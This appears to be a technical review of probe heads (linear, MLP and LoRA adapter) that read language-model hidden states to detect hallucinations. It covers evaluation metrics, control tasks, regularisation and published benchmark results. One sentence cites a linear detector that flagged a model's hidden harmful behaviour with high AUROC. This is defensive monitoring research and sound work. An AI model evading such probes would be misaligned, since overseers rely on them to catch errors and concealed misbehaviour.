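# Linear, nonlinear and fine-tuned probe heads for detecting hallucinations

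## The three kinds of probe head and how they are scored

Large language models sometimes write text that is fluent, plausible and false, which researchers call hallucination. One family of methods detects hallucinations with a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers the language model computes internally as it processes the text. The probe returns a probability that the text is wrong. Probes need little extra computation because the language model has to compute those numbers anyway.

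A probe is a classifier trained on a language model's internal vectors, each labelled correct or hallucinated. The simplest option is logistic regression. A small neural network can draw a more complicated boundary between the two classes, and fine-tuning alters the language model itself so that its vectors become easier to classify. Published comparisons disagree about whether the added complexity helps. If a larger classifier scores higher, it may have found structure in the vectors that logistic regression missed, memorised quirks of the training set, or learned to detect errors more or less from scratch.

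### What counts as a hallucination

*Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025) gives the usual broad definition of hallucination as output that seems plausible but lacks factual support. Researchers need a narrower definition to train a classifier, and they have settled on two. In the simpler one, they label a whole answer or statement as either true or false. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) uses this definition.

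The other version uses the entity as its unit, such as a name, date, place or citation. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) chose it in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* because a long response usually mixes correct and invented details, which a single label for the whole response can't separate. They took the framing from *HalluEntity*, a dataset by Yeh and colleagues (2025) that marks the invented entities in 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. Entities also have clear boundaries in the text, so a detector can flag one as soon as it appears, without waiting for the end of the sentence.

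Entity labels fit errors badly when the entities are real but the relation between them is false. Preiß cites Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT falsely said had served time in prison for bribery. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and reduce it by counting an entity as correct only if it exists and fits its sentence, so a real date attached to the wrong event is a hallucination. They sometimes label a longer phrase when the error isn't in any single name or number.

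Entities that the annotator could not verify either way also count as hallucinated. A true but very obscure citation can therefore have the same label as an invented one, so a probe might score well partly by detecting obscurity.

### Linear, MLP and adapter heads

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, which several of the studies use, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the last token of an answer can reflect the whole answer and the question before it.

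Training a probe requires choosing a layer. Aiersilan trains a separate probe at every layer and reports the best one. Obeso and colleagues fix the layer at 95% of the model's depth, rounded down, which is layer 30 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The linear probe is logistic regression on one hidden state h:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in h, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, a total of 4,097 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. The language model is frozen, meaning that its own weights don't change. The vector w defines one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the probe's output depends only on how far h lies along that direction.

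*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) credits the first linear probes to a 2017 workshop paper by Alain and Bengio. They trained a simple classifier on each intermediate layer of a neural network to see how well that layer separates the classes. A successful classifier indicates that the information is present at that layer, but does not show whether the network uses it.

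An MLP probe (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron) puts one or more nonlinear layers between the hidden state and the output. With two of them the formula becomes

p = σ(w·g(W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂) + b)

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and g is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The function g is essential. Without it the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and the whole expression would collapse back into logistic regression.

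An MLP probe can separate some groups that a linear probe cannot. Suppose hallucinated items lie at both ends of some direction and correct items lie in the middle. No single threshold along that direction separates the two groups, but an MLP can combine two thresholds. Studies differ on whether hidden states actually contain arrangements like this.

Aiersilan's MLP has hidden layers of 256 and 64 units. It has about 1.07 million trainable parameters, 260 times as many as the linear head. The first weight matrix (4,096 × 256) contains a little over a million of them, and the later layers add about 17,000. The network ends with a softmax over two classes instead of the sigmoid in the formula above, which adds 65 parameters and makes no practical difference. The language model is frozen, as it is for a linear probe.

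In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, an early use of a nonlinear head for hallucination detection. They trained a small network on a language model's hidden states to classify statements as true or false. Aiersilan's probes follow the same method, including its use of the hidden state at the answer's last token.

The adapter probe keeps the linear head and changes what goes into it. Low-rank adapters, better known as LoRA, are a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. Take a weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns. Instead of retraining W, one adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

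W becomes W + BA

Here A is an r × d_in matrix and B is a d_out × r matrix, where the rank r is small. Training adjusts r × (d_in + d_out) numbers, whereas full retraining would adjust d_in × d_out. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Obeso and colleagues insert adapters into all the layers before the head and train them jointly with it. They call the result a LoRA probe. Its formula looks almost the same as the linear one,

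p = σ(w·h′ + b)

except that h′ is the hidden state that the altered model computes. The prime hides a good deal. An MLP probe works on the one vector h that the frozen model produced for a token, and information missing from that vector is out of its reach. Adapters act in all the earlier layers, so training can change what those layers compute and what they collect from earlier tokens. As a result, h′ may contain information that h never did. The same altered weights can also change the text that the model writes, and Obeso and colleagues add a penalty during training to limit that drift.

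Adapter probes are by far the largest of these heads, though their exact size depends on the rank and on which matrices get an adapter. A block of Llama-3.1-8B has seven weight matrices, four in its attention part and three in its feed-forward part. The key and value matrices map 4,096 dimensions to 1,024, and the feed-forward part is 14,336 wide. At rank 16, for example, adapters on all seven matrices have about 1.3 million parameters per block. A head at layer 30 has 30 blocks below it, so the total is about 39 million parameters, roughly 9,600 times the size of the linear head but only about half a percent of the language model's own weights.

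These parameter counts should be compared with the amount of training data. Aiersilan caps each dataset at 400 items and trains on 70% of them, which leaves 280 labelled vectors to fit the 4,097 parameters of the linear head. Even this head, the smallest, has more than 14 parameters per training example. All three kinds of head risk overfitting, and the parameter count alone does not show how much a given probe overfits. Control tasks, which train a probe on arbitrary labels, are one way to find out.

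### Supplied answers and a model's own text

The studies also differ in where the text comes from. In the supplied-answer setting, which Aiersilan calls the paired-label protocol, a benchmark provides both a true and a false answer. The researcher appends one of the answers to the question, runs the language model over the combined text once, and trains the probe on the hidden state at the end. For TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, Aiersilan pairs the correct choice with a randomly drawn wrong one. In a synthetic set covering facts such as world capitals and chemical symbols, the true and false statements differ in a single meaningful token.

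This gives clean labels and almost exactly balanced classes. But the language model did not write the answers, and might never have written the false ones. So the probe learns to separate true from false text that a model has read, which may not be the same problem as detecting that model's own mistakes. The false answers may also differ from the true ones in style. In HaluEval, another of Aiersilan's benchmarks, GPT-style models generated the hallucinated answers.

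In the own-text setting, a language model writes freely and its text is labeled afterwards. Obeso and colleagues gave their models prompts that ask for long, detailed answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet to extract the entities and check each one with web search. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a similar method, with Google's Gemma generating the text and Gemini 2.5 checking it. The hidden states sometimes come from a different model than the text. Liang and Wang train their probes on Qwen2.5-7B, but two of their four test sets consist of answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

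Own-text data is closer to how people would use a detector, but its labels are noisier. When Obeso and colleagues had a person independently check 50 entities, the person agreed with Claude on 84%. They also planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling pipeline caught 729 and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. A probe that detected real errors perfectly would therefore still get an imperfect score. A flexible head might even score slightly higher by learning the annotator's habits, without getting better at detecting hallucinations.

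### From token scores to AUROC and R@0.1

In the entity-based studies, the probe assigns a probability to every token, so every token needs a label. Obeso and colleagues give each token the label of the entity that contains it, and label every token outside an entity as not hallucinated. This is somewhat crude because, as they point out, perhaps only the final "02" in the phrase "born in 2002" is wrong.

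For evaluation, each entity gets a span-max score, which is the highest score among its tokens. If the tokens of an invented date score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the date scores 0.7. One high-scoring token is therefore enough to flag an entity, even a correct one.

The evaluation covers only entities that the annotator has already marked, so a false alarm on an ordinary word between them does not lower the probe's score. In actual use the entities are not marked, so Goodfire trains one probe to find candidate entities and another to classify them. The scored unit is larger on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with no entities to mark, where Obeso and colleagues take the highest token score in the entire solution. Extra tokens can raise this maximum but not lower it, so the length of a solution may affect its score.

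Most of the studies summarise a probe's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Aiersilan labels truthful answers as 1, while Obeso and colleagues label hallucinated entities as 1. This difference doesn't affect AUROC, because reversing both the labels and the scores separates the two classes equally well.

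The other common measure is R@0.1, the recall at a 10% false positive rate. This is the share of hallucinated items the probe flags when its threshold is set so that it also flags 10% of the correct items.

As a made-up example, suppose a probe gives ten correct entities the scores 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80, and gives four hallucinated entities 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90. This makes 40 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct entity. The hallucinated entity scores higher in 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 34 of them, so AUROC is 34/40, or 0.85. For R@0.1, only one of the ten correct entities may score above the threshold, so the threshold is just above 0.55. Two of the four hallucinated entities score above it, so R@0.1 is 0.5.

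Suppose another probe gives the correct entities the same scores but gives the hallucinated ones 0.28, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. The number of winning pairs is 6 + 9 + 9 + 10, which is 34 again, so AUROC is still 0.85. But three of the four hallucinated entities now score above the threshold, so R@0.1 rises to 0.75. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use, while R@0.1 measures recall at a single threshold where false alarms are fairly rare.

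The two measures can rank the heads differently. Obeso and colleagues report that on MATH, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, the adapter probe has a higher AUROC than the linear probe (0.875 versus 0.864) but a lower R@0.1 (0.648 versus 0.688).

Small differences in AUROC also deserve some caution when the test set is small. Aiersilan holds out 80 of 400 items, split about evenly between true and false. That gives around 1,600 true-false pairs, so a gain of 0.01 in AUROC means that about 16 pairs changed order.

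Neither number gives the share of flags that are right, because that depends on how common hallucinations are. If 100 of every 1,000 entities are hallucinated, a probe with an R@0.1 of 0.7, about what Obeso and colleagues' best probes reach on long answers, catches 70 of the 100. It also flags 90 of the 900 correct entities, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

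## What a probe's accuracy can prove

Accuracy on held-out items shows that a probe can predict the labels from the hidden states. It doesn't show how much of the necessary computation the language model had already done. The hidden state may contain a number that is high for true statements and low for false ones, which the probe only has to find. Researchers then say that the probe reads the representation. But the hidden state may merely identify the words, in which case the probe has learned the task itself by working out which words tend to go with which label.

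The difference matters less to someone who only wants a detector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a simple linear detector that recognised a language model's hidden harmful behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The survey accepts the detector as useful even though it explains nothing about the mechanism. But a probe that has memorised words will fail on words it has never seen, so even a practical user has some reason to check whether a probe has done this.

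### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test that a probe can pass only by memorising. They worked on part-of-speech tagging, in which a classifier gives each word one of 45 grammatical tags. They used hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, and sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of English.

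The control task gives every distinct word a random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real tags, and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Nothing that ELMo has learned about grammar helps predict these tags, but a probe that memorised the tag of "dog" from the training sentences also gets "dog" right in new ones. The best possible control accuracy is therefore close to the share of test words that also occur in the training set.

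In a better-known experiment from 2017, Zhang and colleagues gave each training example its own random label and showed that neural networks can fit such labels. No classifier can then do better than chance on new examples, so its test accuracy would not reveal how much it had memorised. When labels recur, memorising raises test accuracy as well as training accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a difference between two accuracies:

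selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their results for the first layer of ELMo, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

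The large MLP beats the full linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. This shows that the MLP could have memorised parts of speech, though it doesn't prove that it did. That possibility makes the MLP's 97.3% weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points, so the MLP apparently needed very little of its capacity for that task.

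Dropout, the usual precaution against overfitting, randomly switches off inputs and units during training. It did not help, leaving the large MLP's selectivity at 4.1. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a penalty on large weights all worked better, though only at some settings.

MLPs are sometimes more selective. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained an MLP with one hidden layer on RoBERTa, a later language model. It reached 96% on part-of-speech tagging and 63% on a control task, a selectivity of 33 points. That is higher than the 26.0 of Hewitt and Liang's full linear probe, but the set-ups differ. Starace and colleagues used 17 tags and stopped training on the control task after as many steps as the real task had needed. If memorising takes longer than learning to tag, stopping then lowers the control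 accuracy. Selectivity therefore depends on the whole training procedure, including the type of head.

Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically, and here the MLP's advantage may well be real. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0%, and an MLP with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. When they chose the settings for high selectivity, the gap narrowed to 91.0% against 92.8%. They concluded that ELMo contains some information about sentence structure that a bilinear function cannot extract. The same pattern on hallucination labels would support using an MLP head.

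### How much a linear head can memorise

Linear probes memorise too, as the 71.2% on meaningless tags shows. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the exact limit for two classes. Take N points in D dimensions, and count the ways of dividing them into two classes that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. The number is

C(N, D) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D−1)]

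The points have to be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points in a plane lying on one line. The constant b in logistic regression means the boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin. It counts as one extra dimension, so a hidden state of 4,096 numbers gives D = 4,097.

The two-dimensional case can be checked by hand. A linear probe there has three parameters, two weights and a constant. A straight line can separate three points under all 8 possible labellings, four points under 14 of 16, and six points under 32 of 64, or half.

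The fraction of labellings of N hidden states that a linear head can fit equals the chance of getting at most D−1 tails in N−1 tosses of a fair coin. Here D is 4,097. For 4,097 hidden states, the head can fit every labelling, because 4,096 tosses always give at most 4,096 tails. For 8,194 hidden states, the chance of at most 4,096 tails in 8,193 tosses is exactly one half. The fraction falls sharply around this point, from about 98% for 8,000 hidden states to about 1% for 8,400.

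Aiersilan's training sets have 280 hidden states each, far below the limit, so a linear head can fit all 2^280 labellings of such a set. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the labels mean anything. The much larger MLP can also fit every labelling, but its extra parameters aren't needed to memorise the training set. The two heads may still differ in which of the many possible boundaries training finds, and only testing on held-out items can show whether that boundary is a good one.

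Real hidden states are not scattered at random and may lie close to a much smaller subspace. As long as the alignment isn't exact, the theorem still applies, but some boundaries have to pass between points that are very close together. L2 regularisation makes this expensive. It adds the squared length of the weight vector to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = average of −log p(correct label) + λ‖w‖²

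Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the weights keep growing on separable data until the software stops training, because once some w and b separate the classes, doubling both makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss.

Suppose a probe has to give one hidden state a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Then w·h must differ by about 4.4 between them. If the two hidden states are 10 units apart, a w of length 0.44 is enough. If they are 0.1 units apart, w needs a length of at least 44, and the penalty is 10,000 times as large.

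With L2 regularisation, the number of dimensions matters less than how far apart the classes are. If hallucinated items all differ from correct ones along a shared direction, one short weight vector w may work for all of them. Arbitrary labels have no such direction, so fitting them relies on small accidental differences between individual items. A suitable penalty strength λ can make the penalty for this larger than the improvement in fit, while leaving a shared direction usable. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment on grammatical dependencies, weight decay, which applies this kind of penalty to all the weights of a network, lowered the one-layer MLP's control accuracy from 93.0% to 84.3%, but its accuracy on the real task only from 92.3% to 90.5%. Two linear probes with the same formula can also differ a good deal in how much they memorise if their values of λ differ.

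### The argument for using the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading and learning. They define what a hidden state R contains about a label T as the mutual information between the two:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state. If half the statements are true, it is 1 bit. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor given R. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but the expected log loss of any probe on new data is at least as large. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no reason to prefer a weak linear probe, because it underestimates what the hidden state contains.

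Under the same definition, the hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, provided that no two sentences produce the same vectors. The model computes its hidden states from the sentence, and computation cannot add information. It doesn't lose any either, because one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. A perfect probe would therefore tell researchers something about language but nothing about the model, a consequence that Pimentel and colleagues themselves call cynical.

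The text of a statement such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" determines its truth label, because the relevant facts are the same for every item in the dataset. In a balanced dataset, the text therefore contains one full bit of information about the label. The last hidden state can't contain more than that, and it contains just as much if it identifies the text. This also holds for a copy of the model with random weights, since an ideal probe could recover the sentence from the hidden state and look up Australia in an encyclopaedia. The mutual information between the hidden state and the label is therefore the same whether or not the model has learned any geography.

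No actual probe contains enough world knowledge to do this by itself. If a linear head is trained on 280 statements and none mention Australia, the other statements don't reveal its capital. When such a probe judges unfamiliar facts correctly, the world knowledge probably came from the language model. Alternatively, the probe may have found something that tends to accompany falsehood, such as a style of wording or an obscure name. Either way, it makes sense to compare how easily a limited classifier can extract truth from the hidden state with how easily it could do so from the text.

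Pimentel and colleagues largely accept this. They call it ease of extraction and recommend that later work define it properly. Their own experiments show that difficulty of extraction can affect even a search for the strongest probe. They compared BERT, another language model, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. In theory, BERT's hidden states must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. Yet in six of eleven languages, their estimate of that information was no higher for BERT than for fastText, even though they trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the best. They attribute this to the limited training data.

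They also object to control tasks directly. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the task doesn't resemble real language. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Memorising words is also an ordinary part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to penalise a probe for doing it well.

Their defence of memorisation is less persuasive for hallucination. Factual knowledge involves memory, but a researcher studying a language model's knowledge needs the facts to be stored in that model. A probe that has memorised which names are usually wrong supplies part of the answer itself, and what it memorised doesn't help it judge a new name.

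### Control accuracy also depends on the hidden states

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found evidence against an assumption behind control tasks, that hidden states cannot contain the random labels and control accuracy therefore measures only the probe. If this were right, a probe should memorise the labels equally well from any hidden states. But an MLP's control accuracy fell from 69.6% on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to 45.7% on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. With logistic regression, it fell from 48.8% to 35.8%.

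A plausible explanation is that the trained model makes it easier to tell which word a hidden state belongs to. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), and they suggested that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. We can therefore use selectivity to compare two heads on the same hidden states, but a comparison between layers or models also reflects how easy it is to memorise from their hidden states. Li and colleagues' two heads also had different inputs, as the logistic regression used only the last layer while the MLP used a learned mixture of layers.

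They also tried changing what the model computes, by placing 200 trainable vectors in front of the input and training them to make GPT-2 itself produce the right tag. The method reached 94.3% on the trained model but only 13.1% on the random copy, where always guessing the most common tag gives 12.6%. By that test, the method learns almost nothing on its own. But with the trained model it also reached 74.5% on the control task, the highest of the three methods, and so had the lowest selectivity.

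Li and colleagues note that such trainable vectors work somewhat like adapters. The contradiction is therefore relevant to adapter probes, because testing them with a random model and with random labels might also lead to opposite conclusions.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring effort as well as accuracy. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they both had a trained probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label would take −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for a guess between two classes (p = 0.5), 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 and 6.6 bits at p = 0.01. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

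One way is to send the weights, which Voita and Titov call the variational code:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The vectors xᵢ are the hidden states, the yᵢ are their labels, and θ is the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probability distribution α for the weights, and training turns it into β. The expectation E averages over weights drawn from β. The term KL(β ‖ α) measures how far β has moved from α, in bits. It grows with the number of weights that need to be precise, while the other weights add few bits.

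The online code avoids sending weights at all. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without compression. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their hidden states)

K is the number of classes, and θᵢ are the weights after training on the first i blocks. A probe that does well after a few examples gives a short code.

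On Hewitt and Liang's tagging data, an MLP with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. The variational code lengths differed much more, at 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. With ELMo's initial word vectors, which don't yet include context, accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but those tags still needed the longer code (267 kilobits against 163). Description length ranked the two tasks correctly in all ten probe settings tested with these vectors, while accuracy ranked them wrongly in eight.

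Two heads with equal final accuracy can have different code lengths. In a made-up example, 280 balanced true/false labels take 280 bits uncompressed and are sent in blocks ending at labels 35, 70, 140 and 280. The first block takes 35 bits with either head. The linear head then averages 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 bits per label in the remaining blocks, while an MLP that needs more examples averages 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5. The linear head's total is 161 bits and the MLP's is about 194. Both reach 0.5 bits per label, but the linear head does so with fewer examples. If the MLP needed far fewer bits in the last block, its total could be the shorter one, which would justify its extra capacity.

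Description length has its own weaknesses. It penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a linear head without L2 regularisation could have a long code just because its weights grew too large. Voita and Titov showed that the method is stable on about 950,000 labelled words, but it may not be stable on a few hundred answers. A short code shows only that the labels are easy to predict from the hidden states. If false answers happen to be longer than true ones and the hidden states reflect this, the code will also be short.

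### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, stay closer to mutual information but restrict the predictor. They choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear heads, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

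I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the hidden state, Y is the label, and ∅ means that the predictor receives no hidden state. The difference I_V is the usable information. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals ordinary mutual information.

An encrypted message illustrates the difference between total and usable information. An eavesdropper with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does. For a reader who can't break the code, its usable information is close to zero. Decrypting the message creates usable information, whereas no computation on the message can increase its mutual information with the plans. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about hidden representations, that one which encodes a label in a highly nonlinear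 way can have high total information but little that a simple predictor can use.

A linear head can get almost no usable information about truth from the raw text of "The capital of Australia is Sydney", but a language model might turn that text into a vector that provides it. The same distinction clarifies whether an adapter adds information. If every text has its own hidden state h, the altered hidden state h′ cannot contain more information about truth than h, but it can contain far more that a linear head can use.

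Two probe heads can have the same accuracy but provide different amounts of usable information. For example, two heads might each classify 90% of balanced labels correctly. The first is always 90% confident. The second is 99% confident on four fifths of the items and 54% confident on the rest, and its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits for the first head and 0.26 bits for the second. If each head is the best member of its family, the usable information is 0.53 bits for the first and 0.74 bits for the second. The second head also separates clear cases from doubtful ones, which accuracy does not measure.

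If the best linear head and the best MLP reach the same log loss, the nonlinear layers have added no usable information. Usable information doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right weights, so it would be equal for the two heads, but the description length could still be shorter for the one that learned from fewer examples. If the MLP family includes the linear heads, its usable information can't be lower than theirs. A higher value for the MLP would mean that some information is accessible only to nonlinear functions, provided that the estimate is reliable.

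Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate of usable information made on training data by a term that grows with how well the probe family can match random labels. A linear head without regularisation can match any labels on 280 hidden states, so the bound is useless for it. They also prove a bound for linear regression with a limit on the size of the weights, which acts much like L2 regularisation. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Even so, with 280 examples, 90% confidence, and inputs and outputs of length at most 1, the guaranteed error is about 1.9 in natural-log units. The usable information cannot exceed 0.5 under these conditions, so a researcher with a dataset of this size still has to rely on held-out tests.

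## Experiments on supplied answers

When a benchmark supplies the answers, linear and MLP probes score almost the same on held-out items. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared the two heads on three frozen models and three datasets in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They used 4,135 items from TruthfulQA, 20,000 from the dialogue part of HaluEval and 5,848 from FaithDial, a set of conversations in which each reply should be faithful to a source text. Their linear probe was logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty, and their MLP had one hidden layer of 256 units and 30% dropout. They tested both with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the items into five parts, trains a probe on four of them and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been tested on once.

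Their AUROC values, with the linear probe first and the MLP second, were:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval dialogue | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.937 / 0.938 | 0.963 / 0.962 | 0.951 / 0.950 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.940 / 0.941 | 0.960 / 0.959 | 0.955 / 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.943 / 0.944 | 0.961 / 0.960 | 0.957 / 0.955 |

The two heads' scores never differ by more than 0.002, and both average 0.952. Lee and colleagues picked the layer where logistic regression did best, so the MLP might have scored slightly higher at another layer. They conclude that the boundary between correct and hallucinated items is overwhelmingly linear, and they attribute most of the signal to a difference between the two classes' average hidden states.

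They also trained an MLP in the style of SAPLMA at the same layers, and it averaged 0.919. They attribute its lower score to the linear boundary. But their 256-unit MLP reached 0.952 on the same hidden states, so a nonlinear head doesn't have to score lower. The size or training settings of the SAPLMA version are more likely causes.

Aiersilan found much the same across 12 model-dataset pairs, using instruction-tuned versions of the three models with weights compressed to 4 bits. With each head at its own best layer, the biggest difference was 0.010, for Qwen on TruthfulQA (0.925 for the MLP and 0.915 for the linear probe). On average, the MLP was ahead by less than 0.002.

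### Regularisation can decide the winner

Software usually sets the strength of the L2 penalty through a number C, where smaller values mean a stronger penalty. In scikit-learn, a common Python library, λ = 1/(2CN), where N is the number of training examples. Changing C from the default of 1.0 to 0.001 makes the penalty 1,000 times as strong.

Lee and colleagues tried both values of C on instruction-tuned versions of their three models. At the best layer, logistic regression averaged 0.935 with C = 1.0 and 0.957 with C = 0.001. They also trained two MLPs, one on the full hidden state and the other on its top 64 principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most.

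| MLP input | MLP AUROC | Difference from linear, C = 1.0 | Difference from linear, C = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.950 | +0.015 | −0.007 |
| 64 principal components | 0.938 | +0.003 | −0.019 |

The same MLP is better than logistic regression by 0.015 or worse by 0.007, depending on one setting of the linear probe. For the MLP on the full hidden state, this reversal occurs on each of the three datasets. The gap of 0.007 isn't conclusive either, because Lee and colleagues chose C = 0.001 for the linear probe after trying a range of values but mention no similar search for the MLP, which might also have improved with tuning.

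Their results show less clearly how much the penalty matters for the base models. They report an average AUROC of 0.952 for logistic regression with the penalty, but without it they give 0.928 in one place and 0.950 in another, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

However, there is independent evidence that the effect can be large. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, used RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked the unsupported parts of answers that six language models wrote from given passages. They ran the answers through four other models and trained logistic regression on the hidden states, averaged over each answer. With 15,090 training answers and C = 1.0, it scored between 0.786 and 0.851 on the test set. When they used the training data to choose C, it scored between 0.886 and 0.900.

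The improvement was roughly 0.04 for the smallest model and 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B. At C = 1.0 the probe had nearly memorised its training set, with a training AUROC as high as 0.9995. Keeping C at 1.0 but reducing the hidden state to 512 principal components worked almost as well as tuning C (0.879 to 0.894). Rathmayr and colleagues did not test an MLP, but if they had compared one with their untuned linear probe, even a mediocre MLP's result could have been mistaken for proof of nonlinear structure.

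Aiersilan's linear probe had almost no L2 penalty. The training settings shrink each weight by one part in ten million per step, and 30 passes through 280 examples in batches of 128 take only about 90 steps. Such short training also limits how large the weights can grow, which regularises the probe somewhat. But the MLP had 20% dropout as well, and tuning the linear probe's penalty could plausibly change its AUROC by more than the largest gap between the heads, 0.010.

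### How much a tie can rule out

Two heads can also appear equal because the test set is too small to tell them apart. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982. For an AUROC of A, measured on m hallucinated and n correct items, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Here Q₁ estimates the chance that two random hallucinated items both score higher than one random correct item, and Q₂ estimates the chance that one random hallucinated item scores higher than two random correct items. These terms account for the dependence among the mn pairs, since one badly scored item affects many pairs.

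Aiersilan's linear probe has an AUROC of 0.914 for Llama on TruthfulQA, with about 40 test items of each kind. This AUROC gives A² = 0.8354, Q₁ = 0.8416 and Q₂ = 0.8729. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.0786, 0.2428 and 1.4639, which add up to about 1.785. Dividing by 1,600 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.033. The 95% interval is roughly 0.85 to 0.98.

A difference between two heads is more precise than this, because both heads score the same items and an unusually hard test set lowers both results. If r is the correlation between their errors, the standard error of the difference is

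SE(difference) = SE × √(2(1 − r))

Aiersilan doesn't report r. Even if r is as high as 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.015, so the heads would have to differ by about 0.03 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. An MLP advantage of 0.02 on TruthfulQA could easily go unnoticed.

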